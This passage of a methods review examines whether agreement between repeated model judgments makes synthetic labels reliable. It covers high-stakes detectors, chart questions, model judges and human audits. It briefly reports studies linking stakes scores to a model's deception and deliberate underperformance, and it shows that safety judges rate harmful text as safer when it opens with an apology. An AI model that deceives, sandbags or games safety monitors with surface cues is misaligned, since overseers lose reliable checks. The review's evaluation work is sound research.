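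The annotators almost certainly saw only retained items. The paper does not state this explicitly, but it describes a random selection "from each evaluation dataset", and it describes removing ambiguous cases as the last step in making those datasets. So there are no human labels for the discarded items to compare with the rest. GPT-4o may have discarded conversations that people would also find unclear, or clear ones that were difficult only for the model. Having people label even 40 discarded items per set would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

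### Detectors scored against GPT-4o's labels

The detectors' results depend on these labels. McKenzie and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen high-stakes item above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The detectors scored above 0.99 on synthetic messages held back from training and averaged about 0.92 across the six test sets.

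GPT-4o's labels were the standard in both cases, so the drop from 0.99 to 0.92 measures how well the detectors apply GPT-4o's distinction to text that GPT-4o did not write. This is useful to know because real users do not write like GPT-4o, but it does not show whether the distinction is right.

In a rough comparison with GPT-4o's labels as the standard, the annotators would score lower than their own detectors. On a balanced test set, the AUROC of a labeller who answers only "high" or "low" equals that labeller's accuracy, so the annotators would get about 0.87. Using their full 1-to-10 scores would probably raise this figure. The detectors' higher score would not show that they identify high stakes better than the people who defined the term.

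Other language models were also scored against GPT-4o's labels. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and DeepSeek V3, prompted to reason before they classified each item, both reached an AUROC of about 0.96. This suggests that other models share GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, though they could all be mistaken. Neither beat a Llama model with a carefully tuned prompt. McKenzie and colleagues think this is probably because models interpret a subjective concept differently and because the researchers did limited work on the prompts. If the first reason is right, a model lost points for disagreeing with GPT-4o even if people would have agreed with that model.

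McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors "may simply learn to replicate GPT-4o's specific interpretation" instead of a broader notion of high stakes, but they defend the approach on two grounds.

They reply first that the human check shows GPT-4o's interpretations are consistent and in line with human ones. That is a fair reading for the retained items in five of the six sets. They add that the detectors do worse on conceptually ambiguous datasets, where annotators also agree less, and they regard this as a normal difficulty of monitoring for fuzzy concepts. The results don't fit this explanation very well. On Mental Health, where annotators matched GPT-4o 92% of the time, the detectors did worse than nearly every other method tested. On Aya Redteaming, where people agreed least, the detectors beat every other method except the prompted Llama model they were built from.

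The second reply is that GPT-4o's labels correlate with some dangerous behaviour that other researchers had identified independently. McKenzie and colleagues compared stakes scores with measures of deception by Llama-3.3-70B. Deception rose with the stakes in a dataset of lies and in one of deliberate underperformance. Two other datasets showed no clear relation, and in a fifth, about disclosing possible rule violations to an auditor, deception fell as the stakes rose. In an appendix, they describe the results as "still very unclear". Even a strong correlation would have supported the labels only indirectly, because a conversation can be high-stakes without any deception. Prompts designed to put a model under pressure tended to receive higher stakes scores, which is more relevant evidence, but it also doesn't help much in deciding where to draw the line between high and low stakes.

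### Repeated labelling in related work

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used a similar pipeline to build detectors for concepts such as ambition and envy, with safety monitoring as a later goal. GPT-4o wrote pairs of short texts, one with the concept and one without, and then labelled each text again. The researchers kept a pair only if its two new labels were opposite. They checked the labelling prompt against four human annotators and found it 98% accurate for ambition and 93% for envy. These accuracies describe the easier texts, because the researchers had first removed those on which the annotators split evenly or marked too many doubts. This cut the ambition sample from 397 to 360 and the envy sample from 500 to 471.

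Safety researchers may run one model several times for reasons other than filtering. In *The Safety Operator* (2026), a model judge grades each response five times at temperature zero, and the majority verdict is used. The repetition guards against server failures, badly formatted answers and small numerical differences between machines. Disagreement between the verdicts is not a reason to discard a response.

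*Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of hate speech in comments on German newspaper sites, used repeated classification by GPT-4o to find labels that needed human review. GPT-4o classified every item in a test set three times, and the researchers compared its majority label with the existing label. They differed on 314 items, about a fifth of the set. Three annotators then relabelled those items without seeing the earlier labels. They agreed with GPT-4o about 64% of the time and with the original label in the rest, and the corrections raised the share of items labelled hate speech from 20.7% to 25.2%.

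This is a better use of repeated labels than automatic filtering, because people decide the disputed cases. In more than a third of the disputes, the annotators upheld a label that the model's majority vote would have replaced, which shows the risk of letting the vote decide alone. No one reread the remaining four-fifths of the items, so any existing mistake that GPT-4o repeated stayed in the dataset.

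## Repeated judgments by a single model

Self-agreement is a useful sign of confidence if a model that keeps giving the same answer is usually right. Researchers can test this precisely on questions with known answers. Those tests provide the best support for agreement filters, but they also show how often a model repeats a wrong answer. Safety labels have no answer key, so researchers have to compare them with human judgments, and the results are less encouraging.

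### Charts with a known answer

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, tested three open models on questions about charts, such as which bar was tallest or whether a line rose or fell. A program drew each chart from a table of numbers, so it could calculate the correct answer and redraw the chart in another style without changing that answer. It drew every chart eight times, varying the plotting software, colours, fonts, gridlines and other details, while the question stayed the same. Each model answered each of 1,050 questions for all eight drawings of the chart at temperature zero, so any change in its answer came from the look of the chart.

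Self-agreement here is the share of the eight answers that match the most common one or, for numerical answers, the share within 5% of the median. AUROC, used above for detectors, now measures how well self-agreement ranks right answers above wrong ones. Khanbayov and Kurban compared self-agreement with token probability, which is the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer and needs only one run.

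| Model | Accuracy on one drawing | AUROC, self-agreement | AUROC, token probability | Questions with eight matching answers | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64% | 0.864 | 0.771 | 41% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57% | 0.858 | 0.867 | 36% | 86.1% |
| InternVL2-8B | 56% | 0.907 | 0.875 | 27% | 92.3% |

Self-agreement beat token probability on two models, and on the third the difference was within the margin of error. Combining the two signals beat token probability alone on all three models, so the signals miss partly different errors.

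The last two columns show the effect of a unanimity filter, which keeps a question only if all eight answers match. It would raise accuracy from around 60% to around 90% but discard between 59% and 73% of the questions. Between 8% and 14% of the retained answers would still be wrong.

The AUROC figures somewhat overstate how well self-agreement predicts correctness. Khanbayov and Kurban counted a question as right only if more than half of the eight answers were correct. A question on which no more than half of the answers matched therefore counted as wrong almost automatically, and its self-agreement was low by definition. Such questions made up 18% to 28% of the total. Without them, the published counts give an AUROC of about 0.74 for both Qwen models and 0.77 for InternVL2. These lower figures are a better guide to safety labelling, because with two labels and an odd number of runs, one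 label always has a majority.

Khanbayov and Kurban also work out when high agreement guarantees a correct answer. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer with probability *p* and its most common wrong answer with probability *b*. Errors are diffuse at level *L* if

b ≤ (1 − p) / L

If the model's most common answer is wrong, its share is *b*, which cannot exceed 1/*L*. An answer with a share above 1/*L* must therefore be correct. With errors spread evenly over three wrong answers, *L* is 3, and any answer with a share above one third is correct. When only one wrong answer is possible, as in a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", *b* equals 1 − *p*, so *L* is 1 and even complete agreement does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

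Even on charts, wrong answers tended to concentrate. Where the most common answer was wrong, the median *L* was between 1.33 and 1.5, and *L* was exactly 1 in 27% to 31% of cases. The errors also clustered by chart type. For the smaller Qwen model, scatter plots accounted for 150 of the 215 questions with a wrong majority answer. A developer who checks only the average accuracy of the retained items could easily miss such a cluster.

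In a further experiment, Khanbayov and Kurban trained the larger Qwen model on its own majority answers, without any information about which were correct. In all five training runs, self-agreement rose on two types of chart that they had left out of the training, while the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 10 to 27 points. Earlier work on photographs had found gains from similar training, so the harm may depend on how often the majority answer is wrong before training. A developer who trains a labelling model on its own retained labels would run the same risk.

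### Twenty identical wrong answers

Repeating a question with nothing changed between runs does worse in a study of diffusion language models. These models fill in a fully masked answer over many steps instead of writing from left to right. In *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, Amador Díaz López (2026) ran four of them 20 times on each of 400 questions about science, general knowledge, school mathematics and true-or-false logic. All 20 runs gave the same final answer for 84% of the 1,600 model-question pairs.

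With model and test held constant, each ten-percentage-point rise in agreement, the share of runs giving the most common answer, multiplied the odds that this answer was correct by about 1.4. But in 78 combinations (4.9%), the most common answer was wrong even though it appeared in at least 90% of the runs and had emerged early in them. In 77 of those 78, all 20 runs gave the same wrong answer.

The 4.9% underestimates the stable-error rate. It leaves out wrong answers that formed late in a run, but an agreement filter compares only final answers, so it makes no such distinction. The paper's other figures allow a better estimate. The 78 cases were 13.4% of all combinations with a wrong majority answer, so there were about 580 such combinations. Only 256 combinations lacked unanimity, so even if the majority answer was wrong in all of them, about 325 others were unanimous and wrong. That is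 a fifth of all combinations, and 24% of those that a filter requiring 20 matching answers would keep. Such a filter would raise accuracy from 64% to at most 76%.

The chart study had a lower rate of unanimous errors, but it used different models and questions, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Three of the four tests in the diffusion study offer only a few possible answers, which makes repeating the same mistake easier.

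Amador Díaz López also found that how quickly an answer takes shape in a single run predicted whether other runs would disagree, with an AUROC of 0.854. Using this measure instead of repetition could save a pipeline many runs, but because it predicts self-agreement, it would let through most of the same stable errors.

### Model judges compared with people

Judging text quality is more like safety labelling than chart reading is, because the standard is usually human opinion. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges from nine providers, some released as recently as March 2026. Their main source of human judgments was MT-Bench, in which a judge reads two chatbot conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie. They had experts' choices for 2,391 pairs.

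Norman and colleagues had 17 of the judges repeat every judgment three to five times at temperature zero. They also swapped the order of the two conversations to see whether the verdict changed. The table lists seven of the 17, sorted by self-agreement (Krippendorff's alpha).

| Judge | Self-agreement (alpha) | Verdicts changed by swapping the order | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
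| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.406 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.511 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.489 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.916 | 8.8% | 0.486 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 13.7% | 0.376 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.430 |

Self-agreement is a weak guide to which judge to trust. Across all 17 judges, the correlation between self-agreement and agreement with the experts is about 0.19. On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, the corresponding correlation is about 0.32. With so few judges, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

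Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, partly because it repeatedly favoured one position. When the two answers stayed in the same order, only about one run in 200 departed from its majority verdict. Swapping them changed 18.9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench. A verdict that changes with the order must be wrong in at least one of the two orders, so at least 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 18% on JudgeBench were wrong, averaged over both orders. Repeating the question in the same order would have exposed hardly any of these errors.

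The 21 judges matched the human experts on 79% to 85% of the pairs for which the experts had a preference, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, cannot explain the whole gap, because with three equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages leave out pairs that the experts called ties, while the kappas apparently include them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges that picked a winner in those pairs.

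A smaller study found an even wider gap between self-agreement and human agreement. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small local models score 300 responses from 0 to 100. Each model scored every response three times with the same instructions. LLaMA-3-8B gave three identical scores to 97.3% of the responses and Qwen2.5-7B to 92.3%, but the correlation between a model's average scores and the average human scores was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. LLaMA, the more consistent model, scored the responses 23 points higher than the human raters on average, compared with 9.5 points higher for Qwen.

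Tiwari's nine annotators had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, which is unusually high for human ratings of chatbot text. The responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, so the bad ones may have been obvious. If so, the judges failed on a task that people found easy. The judges' correlations also varied a lot by subject. LLaMA's was 0.592 on factual questions and 0.026 on mathematics, so a judge's overall figure can hide a subject on which its scores are almost worthless.

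### What fifty repeats can settle

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used many more repeats but no human labels. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared a pair of answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 86% of a model's verdicts on a question matched its majority verdict. The answers appeared in random order, so the remaining 14% reflects both ordinary randomness and the effect of position.

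Dissent averaged about 3% on 14 of the questions and about 24% on the other 15. A filter would mostly remove questions from the second group, many of which are about writing, coding and reasoning. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers of similar quality, so judges would probably be more consistent on an ordinary mix.

The two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions (76%). This figure and the 86% measure different things. A majority over 50 runs averages out most of the random variation, so if the judges had the same underlying tendencies, their majorities would nearly always match except on close calls. At least some of the seven mismatches therefore reflect lasting differences between the judges. Where a mismatched question has a right answer, at least one judge's majority verdict is wrong. With only 29 questions, however, the 76% has a margin of error of about 16 points.

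Yagubyan calculates that a majority vote needs 11 runs, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of all 50 runs. The resulting estimate is that a benchmark of 100 questions contains about 14 "incorrect" outcomes when the judge is run once per question, and about five when it is run 11 times. "Incorrect" here means different from the judge's own majority verdict, not from a human label.

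### Judges too unstable to filter with

Other judges, by contrast, often disagree with themselves. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench with sampling on. Krippendorff's alpha between the runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the pairs. A filter that required unanimity would discard nearly 39% of these pairs after three runs, and more after five.

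These figures are far below those Norman and colleagues reported for the same benchmark. In their larger study, Llama 3.3 70B, which is closely related to Haldar and Hockenmaier's least stable judge, had an alpha of 0.954. The prompts differed, and Haldar and Hockenmaier used only the 761 pairs with at least two human ratings, but much of the difference presumably comes from sampling settings. A self-agreement figure from one study may therefore not hold for a pipeline with other settings.

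On both MT-Bench and a set of summaries checked for factual errors, the three judges ranked in the same order by self-agreement as by agreement with people. If a judge gives two conflicting answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, so an unstable judge cannot be very accurate. For unstable judges, the extra runs may be more useful for voting than for discarding items. On the summaries, a majority vote over three runs raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% and the DeepSeek model's from 69.8% to 72.3%, without removing any summaries from the dataset.

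### Apologies and safety verdicts

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested self-agreement directly on safety judgments. They collected 2,303 pairs of chatbot responses to prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, toxicity, sexually explicit content and self-harm. Three trained annotators decided which response in each pair was safer, and 11 model judges from 2023 and 2024 did the same at temperature zero.

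Rerunning the judges changed only 0% to 5.7% of their votes, but they matched the majority human verdict on only 62% to 71% of the pairs. Even if every changed vote had been a mistake, most of the disagreements with people would have remained. On self-harm, every judge matched people less than 60% of the time. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the annotators had training and a detailed rubric that the judges did not have.

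Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then looked for cues that the judges might mistake for safety. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so an apology usually accompanies a safe response. They added a sentence such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of a response and left the rest unchanged, including any harmful content. They asked each judge to compare this version with the original, and the correct verdict was a tie. In the table, "preference for the apology" is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge called the apologetic version safer, minus the percentage in which it called the original safer.

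| Judge | Votes changed on rerun | Preference for the apology (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8x7b | 0.0% | 40 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.1% | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 48 |
| Mistral Large | 0.5% | 39 |
| Command R Plus | 0.7% | −2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9% | 67 |
| Command R | 1.6% | −49 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.6% | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | 83 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | 66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | 97 |

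Mistral 8x7b never changed a vote on rerun, yet it strongly tended to rate the apologetic version as safer, even though the apology made no difference to the harm. Only Command R Plus came close to the right verdict. Command R tended to rate the apologetic version as less safe, so the effect differs even between two models from the same developer.

The test is artificial, because nobody normally compares a response with a copy of itself. In a more realistic version, the researchers added the apology to every response from one of two tested models. That model's win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 13 with GPT-4o. These shifts are smaller than in the artificial test but could still reverse a close comparison. Reruns alone changed win rates by less than one point.

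Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that a judge model's votes change on rerun mostly when it finds two responses about equally safe. An agreement filter would remove those pairs but keep a pair in which the judge consistently picks the more harmful response because that response opens with an apology.

### The same response in six languages

In principle, repeating a judgment in another language is a stronger check than repeating it word for word. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini respond to 300 requests about regulated fields such as finance and 56 about violence, crime, self-harm and similar harms. They used Google Translate to translate the English requests and responses into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each version,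 including whether the response was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it contained warnings.

The judges were fairly consistent across languages on requests about violence and similar harms. Their alphas for whether a response was safe ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, and four of the six were at least 0.75. Raw agreement percentages were often higher for the regulated fields but were less informative. Command-A's safety labels matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because it gave nearly every response the same label and was inconsistent about the few exceptions.

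GPT-4o-mini went further and gave the same safety label to each of these responses in all six languages. A filter that required agreement across languages would therefore have kept them all. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the English responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges mostly labelled them safe. GPT-4o-mini's matching labels could not have revealed this disagreement. The study has no human labels to decide between the two views, and reasonable people might side with either. GPT-4o-mini was also judging its own responses, which may have made it more lenient.

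When a label changes with the language, the new label may be right for the translated text, because machine translation can soften a threat or lose a warning. The judges also ran at their default temperatures, so some of the changes are random.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini edit each response about the regulated fields in ten ways, for example by making the tone more formal, shortening the text or moving the verdict to the end. Again, the safety labels matched in a very high percentage of cases, but agreement was much lower after correction for chance.

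### When changing the input helps

The chart study offers the cleanest comparison between repetition and variation. Khanbayov and Kurban also had each model answer eight times about the same drawing, at temperature 0.7. The AUROC of self-agreement was 0.06 to 0.16 lower than with one answer for each of eight drawings, although both methods used eight answers. The definition of a right answer favours the eight drawings in that comparison. Majority voting doesn't rely on that definition, and a vote over eight drawings was still 4.8 to 6.3 points more accurate than a vote over eight answers about one drawing.

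The benefit depended on what changed between the drawings. Answers about the same chart disagreed 45.7% of the time when the drawings came from different plotting libraries, compared with 35.5% when they came from the same one. Bar labels had a smaller effect, bar orientation had a slight effect, and 11 other features had no detectable effect.

In one round of tests, a space in a folder name stopped one of the two plotting libraries from working, and the program drew every chart with the other without warning. The eight versions of each item still differed in colours, fonts and gridlines, but self-agreement did worse than token probability on all three models, and worse than plain repetition as well. When Khanbayov and Kurban fixed the fault and repeated the tests, self-agreement again did better than plain repetition. Visible differences between versions of an item therefore don't guarantee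 a useful test of self-agreement.

Changing the input therefore helps when an error depends on the feature that changes. Swapping two answers exposes a judge that favours one position, and adding or removing an apology exposes one that treats politeness as safety. A labelling pipeline could likewise reverse the order of the labels in its instructions or reword the definition of "unsafe". Yagubyan tried two versions of the judging instructions on ten questions, with 20 runs of each version, and the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. Some of those questions were already close calls, so not all five changes revealed stable errors. Reiter and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale with tweets, where agreement was lower between versions of the task than between repeated runs.

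The developer also has to know how each edit should affect the label. A chart's answer stays the same by construction, and a fair verdict still favors the better answer when the order changes. Paraphrasing or translating an item may change the correct label, so someone should read a sample of the items whose labels changed before treating the changes as errors. Some useful edits should change the label, such as replacing a harmful answer with a real refusal while keeping the apology.

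Varying an item does not expose an error whose cause is present in every version. GPT-4o-mini's labels for the regulated fields stayed consistent across translations into five languages because it applied the same lenient standard in all of them. Translation also leaves an apology in place, so it would not expose an error caused by one. Translating the gym example or changing its tone would not add the weapon, drug or threat that the labelling model uses as a cue. To expose the error, a developer would have to suspect that the model relies on such cues and write items to test for it, or ask people to label some of the items that passed.

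## Human checks of the items a filter keeps and discards

People can estimate the finished dataset's error rate by labelling a sample of the retained items. The filter's contribution also depends on what it discarded, so to measure it, people have to label discarded items too. McKenzie and colleagues apparently did not do this for their high-stakes conversations. Two studies that did are from outside safety, one on customer service and the other on grammar.

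### Transcripts with an intended ranking

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, needed pairs of transcripts in which one was known to be better, so that they could test model judges that score customer-service agents. These agents are language models that talk to customers and use tools such as a booking system. The paper created the difference in quality on purpose instead of paying people to compare transcripts. For each task, such as rebooking a flight, a model wrote instructions that told the agent to perform badly, acceptably or well on one criterion: friendliness, clarity, or solving the customer's problem. The agent then did the task twice under different instructions, and the label marks the transcript from the run that was told to perform better as the better one.

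Such a label can be wrong, because an agent told to be confusing may still explain things clearly. So two model judges compared the transcripts without seeing the instructions, and the pipeline kept a pair only if both judges preferred the transcript labelled as better. If a pair was rejected, the pipeline reran the task up to two more times.

Three open models played the agent: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and nemotron-lightning-3.5. The last two also judged the transcripts, nemotron-lightning-3.5 first and then gpt-oss-120b, which had also written the instructions. Each therefore judged some of its own transcripts. Both transcripts in a pair came from the same model, so a judge's general preference for its own writing would not favour either one. A judge might still miss the kinds of fault it tends to commit as an agent.

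Six people from the authors' company, in two panels of three, compared the transcripts in 150 pairs taken from the dataset before filtering. They did not see the instructions or the judges' verdicts. Each panel's majority vote is the human reference label, and a label counts as wrong below if it contradicts that vote.

| Group of pairs | Pairs | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy (95% interval) |
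|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 150 | 110 | 40 | 73.3% (66–80%) |
| After the first judge | 114 | 96 | 18 | 84.2% (76–90%) |
| After both judges | 104 | 88 | 16 | 84.6% (76–90%) |
| Discarded by the first judge | 36 | 14 | 22 | 38.9% |
| Discarded by the second judge | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80.0% |

The first judge was clearly useful. It removed more than half of the wrong labels and only 13% of the correct ones, leaving 76% of the pairs. The second judge rejected ten more pairs, reducing the yield to 69%, but caught only two of the 18 remaining errors, probably because it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Adding it raised accuracy by 2.3 points on one panel's pairs and lowered it by 1.3 points on the other's. Ten rejections are too few for a firm conclusion, since the true share of correct labels among the pairs it rejects could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

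The labels were correct on 84.6% of the retained pairs and 47.8% of the discarded ones, a difference of 37 points with a margin of error of about 16. This is a better test than comparing the intervals before and after filtering. Those intervals overlap, but comparing them is misleading because the two groups have 104 pairs in common. The filter did separate better labels from worse ones, although nearly half of the pairs it discarded had correct labels and it kept 40% of the pairs with wrong labels.

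The remaining error rate is less certain. An interval of 76% to 90% means that between 100 and 240 of the 1,000 pairs in the finished dataset could have wrong labels. The true number may be higher, because all 150 pairs in the human check came from first attempts, whereas 230 of the 1,000 came from reruns. The reruns involved harder cases, since the judges accepted 68% of first attempts but only 45% of second attempts and 36% of third attempts.

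Errors at this rate limit what the dataset can measure. Chang and colleagues used it to test 25 models as judges, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 85.1%. A model that agreed with the human majority on every pair would score about the same. A higher score near the top of the ranking may therefore mean more agreement with wrong labels.

### When a filter is worth its cost

The average conceals large differences between the three criteria, each of which had 50 pairs in the human check.

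| Criterion | Wrong labels before filtering | Wrong labels removed | Correct labels removed | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 5 of 50 | 2 | 6 | 3 of 42 |
| Solving the problem | 16 of 50 | 8 | 6 | 8 of 36 |
| Clarity | 19 of 50 | 14 | 10 | 5 of 26 |

On friendliness, the filter discarded three correct labels for every wrong one. When 90% of the labels are already right, most disagreements between a label and a fallible judge are the judge's mistakes. On clarity, where the labels were much worse, filtering with the same judges removed nearly three quarters of the errors. A developer who knows roughly how accurate the labels are before filtering can therefore predict whether a filter will help, but measuring that accuracy requires a human check of unfiltered items.

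The filter also did little for telecom support, where conversations had a median of 48 messages and the agent had to follow a 3,715-word policy. It removed two wrong labels and seven correct ones, which raised accuracy from 79% to 80%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the judges found these long transcripts hard to assess, or that there was little room for improvement.

The human labels are not very reliable either. Two annotators on the same panel agreed on 67.6% of pairs on average, and all three agreed on only 77 of the 150. The instructions suggested about a minute per pair, a short time for reading two conversations of 20 or 40 messages each. Some of the 16 surviving "errors" may be mistakes by the annotators or matters of taste.

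PADMÉ is also an easier setting for a filter than a safety pipeline in which one model writes, labels and rechecks every item. Its labels come from the instructions and the verdicts come from reading the transcripts, so the two can be wrong for different reasons.

### Whether the retained pairs are easier

A filter can raise accuracy by removing difficult items along with wrong labels, which leaves an easier test. Chang and colleagues argue that this hardly happened. The annotators rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.49 before filtering and 1.51 after. The pairs the first judge removed had the same average as those it kept. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, also barely changed, rising from 0.350 to 0.383.

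This is good evidence about what people find difficult. By contrast, *MUCH* (2025), a dataset for detecting false claims in model-written text, kept only the items on which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed about every claim. Kappa between human annotators rose from 0.797 before this filter to 0.922 after it, which *MUCH* interprets as a sign that the filter had removed the ambiguous items.

On 22 of the PADMÉ pairs, the human majority supported the label but one of the model judges preferred the other transcript. The filter removed all 22, which made up a fifth of all correctly labelled pairs. They may be the most valuable items in a dataset for finding out which model judges to trust. Chang and colleagues tested the 25 models only on retained pairs, so their results don't show how much harder the removed pairs would have been.

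The filter also changed the mix of criteria, keeping 84% of the friendliness pairs but only 52% of the clarity pairs. That shift alone would have raised overall accuracy from 73.3% to about 75.4%, so most of the 11-point gain came from better labels within each criterion. In the full dataset, reruns restored most of the balance between criteria.

### Unanimous and split verdicts on grammar

Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, used a more typical agreement filter. To train a model that scores corrections of ungrammatical sentences, they needed labelled pairs of corrections to the same sentence. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 each picked the correction it judged better in 8,093 pairs, and the researchers kept only the 4,846 pairs (60%) on which all three agreed.

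Four people then judged 50 unanimous pairs and 50 of the discarded pairs, on which the models had split two to one. They could choose either correction or answer "difficult", and a consensus required at least three of them to choose the same correction. They reached a consensus on 31 of the unanimous pairs and 19 of the split pairs. The models' preference matched the consensus on 24 of those 31 (77.4%) and 11 of those 19 (57.9%).

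| Human verdict | Unanimous pairs (retained) | Split pairs (discarded) |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus for the models' choice | 24 | 11 |
| Consensus for the other correction | 7 | 8 |
| No consensus | 19 | 31 |

Ryu and colleagues conclude that the filter keeps pairs that are less ambiguous and brings the labels closer to human judgment. The first conclusion is well supported, because a gap as large as 31 to 19 would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. The second is weaker, because the difference between 77.4% and 57.9% has a margin of error of about 27 points and could easily be chance. People clearly rejected the models' choice for seven pairs in one group of 50 and eight in the other. In this sample, requiring unanimity mainly removed pairs that people could not settle and did little to reduce the number of labels they would call wrong.

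The filter also kept many unsettled pairs: the people reached no consensus on 19 of the 50 pairs where all three models agreed. The models were instructed to pick a winner even when two corrections seemed close, so their agreement on those 19 pairs may reflect a shared preference. PADMÉ's annotators also had to pick a winner, so some of its "wrong" labels may belong to pairs that people would have called too close to decide.

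A larger comparison with existing human judgments suggests that filtering helps modestly. The majority vote of the three models matched the human choice on 79.0% of pairs from SEEDA, a collection of human preferences between grammar corrections. When the three models were unanimous, they matched it 83.1% of the time. The best single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched it 80.5% of the time without discarding any pairs.

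Agreement can be a much better guide to accuracy when a reader can look up the answer. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a dataset of product information for online shops, labels were 100% accurate when all the model judges agreed and 65.1% accurate when agreement fell below half. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026), a model judge and a separate heuristic grader checked records taken from chemistry articles. A manual comparison with the articles confirmed all 49 records in a random sample of those that both had accepted, though a sample of that size is still consistent with a true error rate of about 6%. Many safety labels are closer to the grammar preferences, where there is no answer to look up.

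### Checking models with other models

Human checks are slow, so some developers ask stronger models to check the labels. In *WildSci*, Liu, Nathani and colleagues (2026) had language models write multiple-choice science questions from research papers, with up to ten options each. A Qwen model and a Mistral model then answered each question four times. The unanimous group contains the questions where all eight answers matched the original label, and the majority group contains those where most did.

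To validate the labels, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro 500 questions with unanimous labels and 500 with majority labels. Flash matched 95.0% of the unanimous labels and 78.6% of the majority labels, while Pro matched 96.0% and 80.2%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the labels are good enough for training. The comparison provides some evidence of label quality, because a stronger model can catch a weaker one's mistakes, and the gap of about 16 points between the groups suggests that unanimous labels are more reliable.

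But when Gemini makes the same error as the Qwen and Mistral models, the check counts it as a confirmation, so 95% agreement is possible at very different error rates. Suppose that Gemini matches 99% of the correct labels. If 4% of the labels are wrong and Gemini never repeats those errors, agreement is 0.96 × 0.99, or about 95%. If 20% are wrong and Gemini repeats four fifths of the errors, agreement is 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.80, which is also about 95%. Using more questions or more Gemini models would not distinguish the two cases.

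Liu and colleagues also report that when the two Gemini models agreed with each other, they matched 98.9% of the unanimous labels. This figure is higher partly because it excludes items on which the two Gemini models disagreed, so the check was itself filtered by agreement.

When most of the models' answers contradicted a question's label, no one checked which answer was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 87.4% of a sample of 500 such questions as clear and answerable, compared with 89.4% in the majority group. Some of the disputed questions may be hard ones with correct labels, which a developer would want to keep.

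In *MeditronFO* (2026), a clinician found factual errors in six of 60 items from a synthetic medical training corpus. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B each flagged only three of those six, and kappa between each model and the clinician was below 0.3. Six errors are too few to estimate how often the models miss errors, but without the clinician, any errors that both models missed would have gone unnoticed.

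### Designing an audit

A sound audit needs a random sample of both retained and discarded items, labelled by people who have not seen the model's label. The simplest approach is to draw the sample before filtering, as Chang and colleagues did. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) did the same for test items that a language model had screened, with two annotators and 50 examples per dataset. Each annotator accepted at least 88% of the items that the model accepted. The model generally accepted no more items than people did, and on some datasets it accepted fewer, which a check of the accepted items alone would not have shown.

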